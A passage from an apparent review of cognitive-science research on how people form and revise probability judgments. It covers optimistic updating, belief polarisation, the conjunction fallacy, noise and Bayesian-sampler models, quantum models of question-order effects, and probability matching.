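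Shah and colleagues simulated Bayesian agents that had no wishes and found that they too seemed to learn more from good news. Five experiments with people, analysed by several methods, gave no evidence of optimistic updating. According to Medical Xpress' *Study casts doubt on claim that people are over-optimistic* (2016), people learned less from good news than from bad when the event was welcome, such as living past 90.

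Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that two earlier studies had also asked people about the average risk, and that the asymmetry remained when the news was classified by their answers. They also objected that nearly all the simulated agents considered themselves less at risk than average. The personal ratio averaged 0.70 in the simulation but 1.12 in their own data, close to the value of 1 at which Bayesian agents show no asymmetry.

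Garrett and Sharot attributed the reversal for welcome events to the range of the scale. Suppose the true figure is 30% and people guess at random between 0 and 100%. Guesses that are too high will miss by 35 points on average, and guesses that are too low by 15. If everyone moves halfway to the truth, downward revisions will average 17.5 points and upward ones 7.5. The larger downward revisions look like optimism if the event is a misfortune and pessimism if it is welcome. Sharot and colleagues had largely avoided the problem by using risks between 10% and 70% and accepting only answers between 3% and 77%.

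If the method creates the asymmetry, the asymmetry should also appear for events that people do not care about. *Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) reported this result in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. One of the neutral events was the next passing car being black (Medical Xpress, *New research casts doubt on claims that people have 'rose-tinted glasses'*, 2021).

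Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, replied that Burton and colleagues had used mostly low figures on a scale from 0 to 100, which produces this pattern. They also added data from a fourth experiment that the pooled analysis had left out. With all 500 people included, three of four supplementary methods no longer showed a significant asymmetry, but the p-values were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.07, which is weak evidence that the asymmetry had gone.

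Garrett and Sharot then tested 100 new people on neutral events with a balanced range of figures. The usual analyses found no asymmetry. Two other analyses found more updating when events turned out to be more likely than expected, and another matched the finding of Burton and colleagues. The same answers led to three different conclusions, which supports Burton and colleagues' complaint that results vary with the analysis. The objection about the scale does not invalidate the original experiment, but the task is a weak test of whether wishes distort belief, because the correct revision has to be inferred from people's own estimates.

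### Feedback of known reliability

Economists avoid this problem by telling people exactly how reliable the news is. Good and bad news can then have separate weights in the log-odds equation. If a signal is right two-thirds of the time, its likelihood ratio is 2, and one good signal and one bad signal should cancel out. A person who starts at 50% and gives good news full weight but bad news half weight will end at 59%.

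Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave 656 students an IQ test and repeatedly asked them how likely it was that they had scored in the top half. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers, and between answers the students received feedback they knew was only partly reliable. The students gave roughly full weight to their priors but adjusted their estimates less than Bayes' rule prescribes after both good and bad news, and they responded more to good news than to bad. When some of the same students judged a robot's performance instead of their own, both the underreaction and the tilt towards good news were much smaller.

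*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) used the same payment scheme with 326 students and a wider set of events. Two events depended on dice, one on past temperatures and one on the student's quiz score. Some students would also win $80 if a particular event had happened, which turned neutral news about it into good or bad news. Each student received three signals about each event, each with a two-thirds chance of being right.

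In Coutts's experiment, however, bad news counted for more than good news. The asymmetry was the same whether or not students had anything at stake, so their wishes probably did not cause it. A similar asymmetry appeared with dice. If Coutts had compared only a student's own quiz score with someone else's, the difference could have been mistaken for a response to threatened self-esteem. The study by Mobius and colleagues is open to that mistake because its only comparison was with the robot.

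Other experiments have not settled which result is typical. Coutts notes that David Eil and Justin Rao found that good news counted for more when people judged their own intelligence and beauty, while Seda Ertac found that bad news counted for more. Kai Barron's *Belief updating* found no difference in how people weighed good and bad news when they stood to gain or lose money, and described results in this field as highly varied. These experiments show that wishes can sometimes bias how people update beliefs about themselves, but not that people generally discount bad news.

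### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on confirmation bias in 1979. They chose 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, to read about two invented studies. One study found that the penalty deters murder, and the other that it does not. One compared states before and after a change in the law, the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result.

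Students on both sides found the study that supported their view more convincing and better conducted. They also said that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views, an effect called belief polarisation.

The first of these results is compatible with Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. Someone who is 90% sure that the penalty does not deter should put the chance that a study is sound at 87% if it supports their view and 59% if it contradicts it, because a surprising result is a reason to suspect a flaw. The contradicting study should still reduce their confidence from 90% to 66%, and reading one study on each side should leave it at 90%. Distrust of surprising results therefore does not explain why both groups became more extreme.

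Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the polarisation. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found it when they asked people how their attitudes had changed, as Lord and colleagues had done, but not when they measured attitudes before and after. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty. They randomly assigned people to receive different evidence, so they did not have to rely on people's memories of their earlier views. People on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence. There is much better evidence that people rate studies in a biased way than that the studies polarise them.

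### How ideal reasoners can move apart

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that polarisation, when it does occur, need not be irrational. They used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which variables affect which others. If the only arrow runs from the hypothesis to the evidence, two people who agree on the likelihoods must move their beliefs in the same direction. If another variable also affects the evidence, they can move them in opposite directions.

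The death penalty can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The result of each study depends on whether the penalty deters and on which way researchers in the field lean. Both people accept these probabilities that a study will report deterrence:

| | Penalty deters | Penalty does not deter |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lean against the penalty | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Researchers lean towards it | 0.9 | 0.6 |

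Suppose one study reports that the penalty deters and another reports that it does not. If researchers lean against the penalty, the probability of this pair of results is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 when the penalty deters and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 when it does not. The pair is then evidence for deterrence, because these researchers would seldom report deterrence unless it were real. If researchers lean towards the penalty, the two probabilities are reversed and the pair is evidence against deterrence.

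A supporter thinks there is a 70% chance that the penalty deters and a 90% chance that researchers lean against it. For the supporter, the likelihood of the mixed pair of studies is 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.225 if the penalty deters and 0.105 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so under Bayes' rule the supporter's belief that the penalty deters rises from 70% to 83%. An opponent with mirror-image priors who applies the same rule to the same two studies ends up with a lower belief, down from 30% to 17%.

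If this explanation is right, both people should respond to the studies in the same direction once they learn which way the researchers really leaned. Jern and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people tended to update in the directions that the networks predicted. But they could not ask the students in the 1979 experiment what they had believed about researchers, so the network shows only that those students' responses could have been rational.

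The network also cannot justify polarisation that people can predict. Before reading the studies, the supporter, like any Bayesian, must expect their belief to stay at 70% on average. Yet people can often predict how their views will shift, for example after choosing a strongly political university.

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kevin Dorst argues that such shifts can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a person can't be sure what it supports. Dorst's example is a search for a word that fits a string of letters and blanks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a word exists and, if it does, a 50% chance of spotting it. Someone who finds a word becomes certain that one exists. For someone who finds nothing, the usual calculation gives 33%, but they may be unsure how much their failure means and drop only to 40%. The average belief across searches then rises from 50%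 to 55%, because a quarter of searches end at 100% and three-quarters at 40%. Beliefs still become more accurate on average, with the mean squared error falling from 0.25 to 0.17.

People who look hard for flaws in an unwelcome study get clear evidence that it is weak if they find one, but ambiguous evidence if they don't. Each search can improve accuracy, while a long series of searches moves opponents apart. Dorst reports a word-search experiment in which people's beliefs diverged in this way. A standard Bayesian who is unsure of their skill at finding words would allow for that uncertainty, so their beliefs would not drift on average. Dorst therefore keeps probabilities but drops the standard assumption that rational people always know what their evidence supports.

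### Choosing a friendly source

Confirmation bias also affects which evidence people look for. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) argue that consulting a source that leans towards one's own view can be the best choice. They use the mathematics of quantum probability to describe a range of sources with different leanings, but the calculation for a single report is ordinary Bayesian updating.

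In one example, a neutral newspaper predicts higher energy prices 69% of the time if prices will rise and 31% of the time if they will not. A reader who is already 90% sure of a rise would still be 80% sure after a contrary report, so reading it could not change their decision. The best newspaper for this reader predicts a rise 99.8% of the time if prices will rise and 82% of the time if they will not. A contrary report from that newspaper would cut the reader's belief to about 8%. Choosing this newspaper, which favours the reader's existing view, reduces the chance of a wrong decision from 10% to 8.4%.

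This result depends on the range of sources in the model, and real newspapers may not offer the same trade-off between leaning and accuracy. It also justifies reading a friendly newspaper only for someone whose mind would be changed by its rare contrary reports, because a reader who explains them away gets no benefit from it.

### Separating wishes from expectations

A Bayesian model can explain why people distrust surprising studies, prefer sources that agree with them, and even shift their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. These explanations hold only if people have the additional beliefs that the model assumes, which researchers would have to measure separately. Counting the same ambiguous evidence twice breaks Bayes' rule, as does giving a welcome signal more weight than an unwelcome one while accepting that both are equally reliable.

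Wishful updating is hard to identify because the welcome answer is often also the expected one. A student who is confident of a high IQ score might discount bad feedback because it hurts, or because it conflicts with what they already believe and so seems unreliable. Students who expect to have done badly should still give good news more weight if wishes are responsible, but less if surprise makes people doubt the feedback. Coutts found a pattern closer to the second prediction. Students who had received more bad signals also gave bad signals more weight, even when the signals were about rolls of the dice. But they knew how reliable the signals were, so a Bayesian who believed the instructions would have given every signal the same weight.

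## Whether probability judgments are consistent with one another

Researchers usually need to know the correct answer to measure base-rate neglect or underinference, but for most everyday questions nobody knows it. For example, there is no agreed probability that a woman someone has just read about works in a bank. Researchers can still check whether a person's answers are consistent with one another, because the rules of probability restrict which answers can go together. Judgments that follow these rules are called coherent.

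The simplest restriction is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so the combination cannot be more probable than A alone. Because this rule holds for any prior and any evidence, unusual background beliefs cannot justify a violation.

### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested the rule with a description of an invented woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement."

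Nearly everyone ranked the second statement as more probable than the first, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. They had expected people to notice that the second statement included the first. When people did not, the researchers made the relation more and more obvious.

| Version of the Linda problem | Share who violated the rule |
|---|---|
| Ranking eight statements, students with no statistics | 89% |
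| Ranking eight statements, doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Choosing between the two statements alone | 85% |
| Rating both statements on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Rating scale, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choosing which statement to bet on for $10 | 56% |
| Rating scale, graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

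Experts also made the mistake of judging two events together more probable than one of them alone. Doctors read about a woman with a blood clot in the lung and ranked how likely she was to have various symptoms, including partial paralysis, which is rare in such patients, and shortness of breath, which is common. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked a common and a rare symptom together above the rare symptom alone. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants gave an average probability of 0.14% to the United States and the Soviet Union breaking off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations.

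Tversky and Kahneman explained this result the same way as the one with the engineers and lawyers, arguing that people judge probability by resemblance to a typical case, a heuristic they called representativeness. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. When other students ranked the statements by resemblance, the average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the ranks for probability.

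Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later evidence that people also commit the fallacy with questions about imaginary aliens, for which they have no typical case in mind. They commit it even when the two halves of the statement concern different people, as in "Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist."

### Whether people misunderstood the question

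Some psychologists replied that the participants were reasoning sensibly about a different question. In ordinary English, "probable" can mean plausible or well supported, and the story is more plausible if Linda is a feminist bank teller. A reader who sees both statements may also take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case it could well be more probable that she is a feminist bank teller.

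Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated both replies. To avoid the word "probable," they offered students bets on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students would win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. Yet 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, which looks more typical of a mostly green die. As for the second reply, 60 of 62 doctors said they had not assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only symptom.

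Misreading still seems to account for part of the effect. According to Costello and Watts, people typically commit the conjunction fallacy in 10% to 50% of answers when experiments use bets or add "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option.

Asking about frequencies also reduces these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. This fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students also estimated how many were over 55. Ralph Hertwig concluded that frequency questions remove the effect altogether, and that the remaining errors came from the ambiguity of the word "and". "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues"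 does in an invitation.

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle whether frequency questions eliminate the conjunction effect through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together and an arbiter runs it. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared the phrase "bank tellers and feminists" with two clearer phrases, one using "and are" and the other "who are". Frequency questions alone did not remove the effect with any of the phrases. When unrelated statements were removed from the list, the effect disappeared for the two clearer phrases, a result that Hertwig and Kahneman interpreted differently.

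Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with a preregistered plan in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect reappeared for Linda but not for James, the other character in the study, and the ambiguity of "and" did not explain it. The fallacy is therefore real, but 85% is close to the highest rate that a problem designed to elicit it can produce.

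### Parts that add up to more than the whole

Judgments can also be incoherent when people divide an event into parts. If the parts don't overlap and together make up the whole event, their probabilities must add up to the probability of that event. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had various causes. The average answer for natural causes was 58%. Other students gave averages of 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, a total of 73%. This excess is called subadditivity, and it grows with the number of parts.

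When there are only two possibilities and one of them must happen, such as rain or no rain, the average probabilities people give usually add up to about 100%. Tversky and Koehler suggested that naming the parts of an event raises its total judged probability by drawing attention to cases that people would otherwise overlook, but they had to assume separately that this does not happen with an event and its opposite.

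### Noise in counting

Costello and Watts proposed that people follow the rules of probability but count unreliably. In their model, someone asked how often it is windy looks through remembered days and counts the windy ones. Each day is misread with a small probability d, so that a windy day counts as calm or a calm day as windy. If P is the true share of windy days in memory, a fraction (1 − d) of those days count correctly, and a fraction d of the others count by mistake:

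average estimate = (1 − d) × P + d × (1 − P) = (1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = 0.25, a probability of 10% becomes an average estimate of 30%, 90% becomes 70%, and only 50% stays the same. Random errors consistently push estimates towards 50% because there are many more chances to count a rare event by mistake than to miss it.

The same formula predicts subadditivity. The estimate for each of n parts includes one d, as does the estimate for the whole, so on average the estimates for the parts add up to (n − 1) × d more than the estimate for the whole. The formula also predicts, without a separate assumption, that the estimates for an event and its opposite add up to (1 − 2d) + 2d, which is 1.

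Costello and Watts also looked for combinations of answers in which the noise should cancel. Under the rules of probability,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

When someone's noisy estimates replace the true values, the average is (1 − 2d) × 0 + d + d − d − d, which is still zero. Another combination is also zero under the rules:

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) = 0

Here the noise terms are d + d − d, so the average should be d. This surplus should be the same for windy and cold days as for sunny and icy ones, whatever their probabilities.

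In the first experiment, 83 people estimated the chances of single and combined weather events in Ireland. In the second, Costello and Watts analysed the answers of 66 people, who also judged events such as "cold and not windy". All answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Combination of estimates | Predicted average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.7 in the first experiment, −3.9 in the second |
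| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) | d | 26.5 |
| Three other combinations with one surplus d | d | 22.5 to 26.2 |
| Two combinations with a surplus of 2d | 2d | 48.7 and 52.7 |

These people's judgments were often incoherent, with the conjunction fallacy appearing in nearly half of their answers. Yet the first combination stayed close to zero, and the surpluses were multiples of about 25. Costello and Watts argue that heuristics could not produce this cancellation unless they already contained the rules of probability.

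That argument is too strong for the first combination, because people could also get zero by averaging. Håkan Nilsson and colleagues had proposed that people average the two separate probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one for "and" and to the higher one for "or". If the weights are two-thirds and one-third for "and", and the reverse for "or", the two answers always add up to P(A) + P(B), so the combination is zero even if people don't know the rules. But averaging doesn't fit how often the fallacy occurs. An average of two unequal numbers is always above the lower one, so the fallacy should happen at least half the time with every pair of events, but with some pairs it is rare. Under the averaging account, random error should also make the fallacy less frequent, but in the second experiment, people with higher estimated noise committed it more often (a correlation of 0.57).

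### How extra noise produces the fallacy

In the simplest version of the noise model, the conjunction fallacy comes from random variation in people's estimates. The average estimate for "A and B" is never above the average for A, but an individual estimate for "A and B" sometimes exceeds the one for A. This can happen at most half the time, so this version cannot explain the 85% rate of the fallacy in the Linda problem. It also cannot explain a higher average estimate for "A and B" than for A.

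Costello and Watts later added the assumption that people misread combined events more often, since there are two things to check. Suppose someone's memory implies a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller, which is coherent. Let d be 0.20 for the single event and 0.25 for the combination. The average estimates are then

bank teller: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.23

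feminist bank teller: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.27

The extra noise pulls the estimate for the combination further towards 50%, so it ends up higher than the estimate for the single event. Anyone who traded bets at prices based on these estimates could be made to lose money whatever happened, like Mary with her two rain tickets.

The reversal depends on the two probabilities being low and close together. If they were 50% and 30%, the same noise would give average estimates of 50% and 40%, in the right order. This matches a pattern Costello and Watts describe in earlier experiments, where the fallacy is most frequent when one event is unlikely and the other is likely.

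With the extra noise, the theory no longer predicts that the first combination cancels exactly. If e is the additional misreading, the combination's average becomes 2e × (P(A) + P(B) − 1), which is zero only when P(A) and P(B) add up to 1. This could account for small departures from zero, such as the −3.9 in the second experiment.

### A few mental samples and a prior

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) derives the same formula from a different idea. It assumes that people recall or imagine a few examples, count how many fit, and combine the count with a prior about what probabilities are usually like. People need the prior because one imagined throw that knocks down a coconut, for example, does not show that every throw will succeed.

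With a standard form of prior, the effect is the same as adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. If S of N samples fit the description,

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. On average S is N × P, so

average estimate = [N / (N + 2β)] × P + β / (N + 2β)

If d = β / (N + 2β), then 1 − 2d = N / (N + 2β), and the formula becomes (1 − 2d) × P + d. The two models therefore make identical average predictions for single events and for events joined by "and" or "or", including the cancellation and the surpluses. Costello and Watts attribute d to misreading, but in this model it comes from a sensible correction for having few samples. The correction makes estimates less coherent, but more accurate overall if the prior is about right.

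Zhu and colleagues also have a counterpart to the extra noise on combinations, because they allow people to draw fewer samples when there are two things to check. With β = 1, three samples give d = 0.20 and two samples give d = 0.25, the values in the Linda calculation. Someone who imagines three women like Linda, none of them a bank teller, answers 20%, while someone who imagines only two, neither of them a feminist bank teller, answers 25%. If people draw new samples for each statement, they judge the combination more probable about 87% of the time, close to the rates Tversky and Kahneman found.

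Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this explanation. The fallacy is usually more common when people choose between statements than when they estimate the probability of each. But a person who sees both statements side by side could use the same samples for both, and should then make the mistake less often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people remember only the totals, not the samples, and may draw more samples when they have to give a number.

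The model is also less Bayesian than its name implies, because it pulls every judgment towards 50%, which a consistent prior could not do. If the four combinations of A and B are equally likely beforehand, each has a prior probability of 25%, so a consistent reasoner would pull "A and B" towards 25%. If people also drew the same number of samples for each question, their average judgments would be coherent and the fallacy would not occur at above-chance rates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people apply the same correction to every judgment because it is often unclear whether an event is simple or combined.

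The two models differ over conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy. In the noise model, people count the icy days and then the frosty ones among them, and misread both. In the Bayesian sampler, they imagine icy days directly and correct the count as usual. The difference matters for this rule:

P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B) = P(A)

Under the law of total probability, P(frost | ice) × P(ice) + P(frost | no ice) × P(no ice) equals P(frost). Estimates from noisy counts satisfy this equation on average, but those of the Bayesian sampler, which corrects sample proportions toward 50%, need not. Suppose ice and frost each occur on 10% of days, and 80% of icy days are frosty. With d = 0.20, which moves each estimate 40% of the way to 50%, the sampler's average estimates give about 33% for the sum and 26% for P(frost).

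### Questions that change the answer

The order of questions can also change the answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Wang and Busemeyer (2013) discuss, Americans answered separate questions about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the question about Gore came first, 76% said he was, compared with about two-thirds when it came second. The share who said Clinton was honest and trustworthy rose from 53% when his question came first to 59% when it followed Gore's.

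A model in which people report a fixed probability cannot produce this effect, but quantum models can, because in them answering one question changes a person's state of mind before the next. These models borrow the mathematics of quantum physics, but Inside Science reported that Zheng Wang does not claim the brain is a quantum computer.

In the simplest version, a person's state of mind is an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. Each question has a "yes" direction and a "no" direction at right angles to it. The probability of "yes" is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the "yes" direction. After the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of that answer. Two questions with different directions are incompatible, meaning that no state of mind can be certain about both. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) presents this incompatibility as a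 key difference from classical probability.

Suppose Linda's description leaves the arrow 20 degrees from "feminist" and 80 degrees from "bank teller", with 60 degrees between those two directions. The probability of "bank teller" alone is cos² 80°, or 3%. To judge the combination, people first consider whether she is a feminist (cos² 20°, or 88%) and then, starting from the "feminist" direction, whether she is a bank teller (cos² 60°, or 25%). The product is 22%, well above 3%, because thinking of Linda as a feminist makes it easier to imagine her as a bank teller. The order matters, since starting with "bank teller" would give 25% of 3%, which is less than 1%. Quantum models therefore assume that people consider the more likely part first.

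Angles chosen to fit one result are weak evidence, but these models also make a prediction that does not depend on the angles:

P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

The share of people who answer the two questions differently should be the same in both orders. On the sheet of paper, if the two "yes" directions are θ degrees apart, anyone who has just answered the first question has a probability of sin² θ of giving the opposite answer to the second, whatever their first answer was, and θ is the same in both orders. This flat version is too simple for the Gallup data, where 8% of those who trusted Clinton then said they did not trust Gore, while 38% of those who distrusted Clinton trusted Gore. But the equality also holds in versions with more dimensions, which allow these rates to differ. In the poll, 22.1% of people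 gave different answers when asked about Clinton first, and 22.5% did when asked about Gore first.

*Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents, and on two laboratory experiments. The results strongly supported it. According to Inside Science, the equality held whenever the two questions were asked consecutively and failed, as the researchers had predicted, in a survey with a third question in between.

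This is an impressive result for a formula with no adjustable parameters, although a survey in which order had no effect would satisfy the equality automatically. The prediction also isn't unique to quantum models. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, a response to Wang and colleagues, presents models in which people sometimes repeat their previous choice. Suppose 30% of people repeat their first answer without considering the second question, and the rest report a settled opinion. In either order, the share of people whose two answers differ is then 70% of what it would otherwise be, so the equality holds. But the rating of whichever politician comes second still moves towards the rating of the first. The equality rules out many models of order effects, but it doesn't establish that judgment follows quantum rules.

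### Comparing the explanations

Data from the Linda problem cannot distinguish between these models. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that any model in which one decision can disturb the next can produce the conjunction fallacy, and that an almost trivial two-state classical model can fit the usual data. More informative comparisons use many judgments from the same people.

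Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues compared the noise model and the Bayesian sampler with the newer quantum sequential sampler in *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities* (2024). The same team had developed the newer model in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (2024). It starts with quantum probabilities and converts them into answers through a random process. Just before the 2020 American election, 1,162 people each made 78 judgments about whether Donald Trump or Joe Biden would win particular states. They also answered three arithmetic questions that tested reflective thinking.

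People's average probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state added up to more than 100%. The excess was about 8.5 points smaller for each arithmetic question they answered correctly. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler both require a total of exactly 100%, so neither can explain this. The quantum sequential sampler came close to the observed trend and also fitted the size of the excess better. However, the questions asked about a Trump win, whereas a strict test would have asked about Biden not winning, and naming a rival may bring extra cases to mind, as naming a cause of death does.

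The quantum model wrongly predicted that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the combination Costello and Watts made famous, would show a trend across levels of reflective thinking. Its value stayed near zero at every level, as the other two models predict. Huang and colleagues attribute the quantum model's error to its assumption that people consider the more likely of A and B first, which stops the quantum effects in "and" and "or" from cancelling. They conclude that no current model is fully adequate.

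Zhu and colleagues had earlier compared the Bayesian sampler with the noise model by asking 59 people about pairs of strongly related weather words. If the noise model is right, people's deviations from four rules for conditional probabilities should average zero. For "icy" and "frosty", all four averages were above zero, as the sampler predicts for improbable events. For "normal" and "typical", which describe common weather, three of the four were below zero, as the sampler also predicts. The sampler best accounted for the average answers of 40 people, and the noise model for those of 18.

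The sampler's advantage over the noise model was less clear when Zhu and colleagues fitted every individual answer instead of each person's averages. The sampler did better if people were assumed to draw no more than about 17 samples. In a second experiment, with 84 people and more weakly related events, the noise model fitted more of them once that limit rose to 24 or above. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a noise model could make the same average predictions as the sampler if it treated conditional probabilities the same way. Extreme answers might distinguish the two, because noisy counting should still produce some estimates near 0% and 100%, while a prior moves every estimate away from those extremes.

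The basic sampler cannot explain the effects of question order, or why listing examples within a single question changes the answer. People judge an event more probable when the question mentions typical examples of it and less probable when it mentions unusual ones, although the event is the same. Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023), in *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, therefore developed a version in which each mental sample resembles the one before. In such a model, the examples in the question can determine where sampling begins, and a short run of samples may stay close to them.

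An earlier comparison by Costello and Watts favoured their noise model over the quantum models of the time, which could not produce the surpluses. The quantum sequential sampler added a source of noise to address this. In all three comparisons, the model that performed best was the testing team's own.

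## From belief to choice

A person can hold coherent probabilities, update them exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and still not choose the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a doctor who correctly puts the probability of disease at one in three might still choose the treatment by tossing a coin. Bad choices are therefore evidence against the decision rule in a Bayesian model, but not necessarily against its account of belief. In practice the two are hard to test separately, because researchers often infer people's beliefs from their choices.

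### Probability matching

Suppose one of two lights comes on at each trial, in random order: the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%. Someone who always predicts the left light is right 70% of the time. Someone who predicts left on a random 70% of trials and right on the other 30% is right less often:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

The second strategy is probability matching. It costs 12 percentage points of accuracy, although the person may know the two probabilities perfectly well.

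In a typical experiment from 1959, Sidney Siegel and Donald Goldstein had students predict over several hundred trials which of two lights would come on. One of them came on 75% of the time. Students who received nothing for a correct prediction ended up choosing that light on about 75% of trials, matching its frequency. The figure was 86% for students who won five cents for each correct prediction, and 95% for those who also lost five cents for each wrong one. Such matching is common, but in 2002 David Shanks and colleagues found that large payments, regular feedback and long practice each led more people to choose the likelier option every time.

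One explanation is that people don't believe the sequence is random. Anyone who found a pattern could be right every time, and looking for one means sometimes betting on the rarer light. Ori Plonsky and Kinneret Teodorescu proposed a similar explanation for repeated choices in general. *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)* (2020) argues instead that people vary their choices because they are unsure what they prefer. In the experiments supporting this view, people who spread their repeated choices widely also tended to do so in a later one-off decision about a policy.

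### Groups that match the posterior

In many tests of Bayesian models, researchers count it as a success when the share of people who choose each answer matches the probability the model gives that answer. Eberhardt and Danks (2011), in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argued that this match should count as a problem. Their main example is a 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Thomas Griffiths on what young children accept as a cause. Children heard about an animal that had the same symptom every day for a week. Each day it felt scared and was also exposed to a different possible physical cause. Children usually doubt that a feeling can produce a physical symptom, but after the story more of them picked fear as the cause. The model predicted how strongly a single child should believe in each cause, but the researchers compared these probabilities with the share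 of children who chose each one.

Suppose the evidence gives three hypotheses posterior probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. A child who wants to be right should choose the third. A Bayesian model with this usual decision rule therefore predicts that every child with the same posterior will choose it. Researchers instead check whether the group's choices split 30%, 30% and 40%, and they take such a split as confirmation of the model.

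According to Eberhardt and Danks, four claims cannot all be true: that people are Bayesian learners, that they choose the option with the highest expected utility, that the experiment gave everyone the same priors and utilities, and that the share of people giving each answer matches its posterior probability. The fourth is the experimental result, so anyone who keeps the first claim has to give up the second or the third. Adding matching as the decision rule would fit the data, but most of these models explain behaviour by showing that it is rational, and matching is not rational if the aim is to be right as often as possible. It would also be odd if people could approximate a difficult Bayesian calculation but then fail at the easy step of picking the largest number.

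One Bayesian defence of matching is that it makes sense when people compete. Suppose food appears at place X 75% of the time and at place Y 25% of the time, and two animals each eat only if they are alone at the right place. If one goes to X 75% of the time and to Y otherwise, the other gets food on 0.75 × 0.25 of its visits to X and 0.25 × 0.75 of its visits to Y. These are equal, so neither animal gains by abandoning matching. But this no longer holds if the animals can share the food, and a child who names the right cause does not prevent others from naming it too. Eberhardt and Danks considered a second defence, from statistical learning theory, and found that it favours random draws from the posterior only in tasks that already call for randomness.

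Another answer keeps the usual decision rule and drops the assumption that everyone is alike. In 1974 the economist Daniel McFadden showed how a group of maximisers can look as if its members choose at random. Each person adds small deviations of their own to a shared set of values and then picks the highest total. For one particular distribution of deviations, the share of people who choose each option is

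share = exp(value) / sum of exp(value) over all options

If the shared values are the three posteriors, the shares come to 32%, 32% and 36%. The most probable hypothesis is still the most popular, but the group's choices do not match the posterior, and Eberhardt and Danks knew of no plausible distribution that would produce a match. The choices match exactly if people compare the logarithms of the posteriors, because the exponential then cancels the logarithm. But this requires deviations of exactly the right size. If they were half as large, 47% of people would choose the third hypothesis instead of 40%. Eberhardt and Danks found this approach interesting because researchers could measure such deviations, but knew of no study of Bayesian models that had done so.

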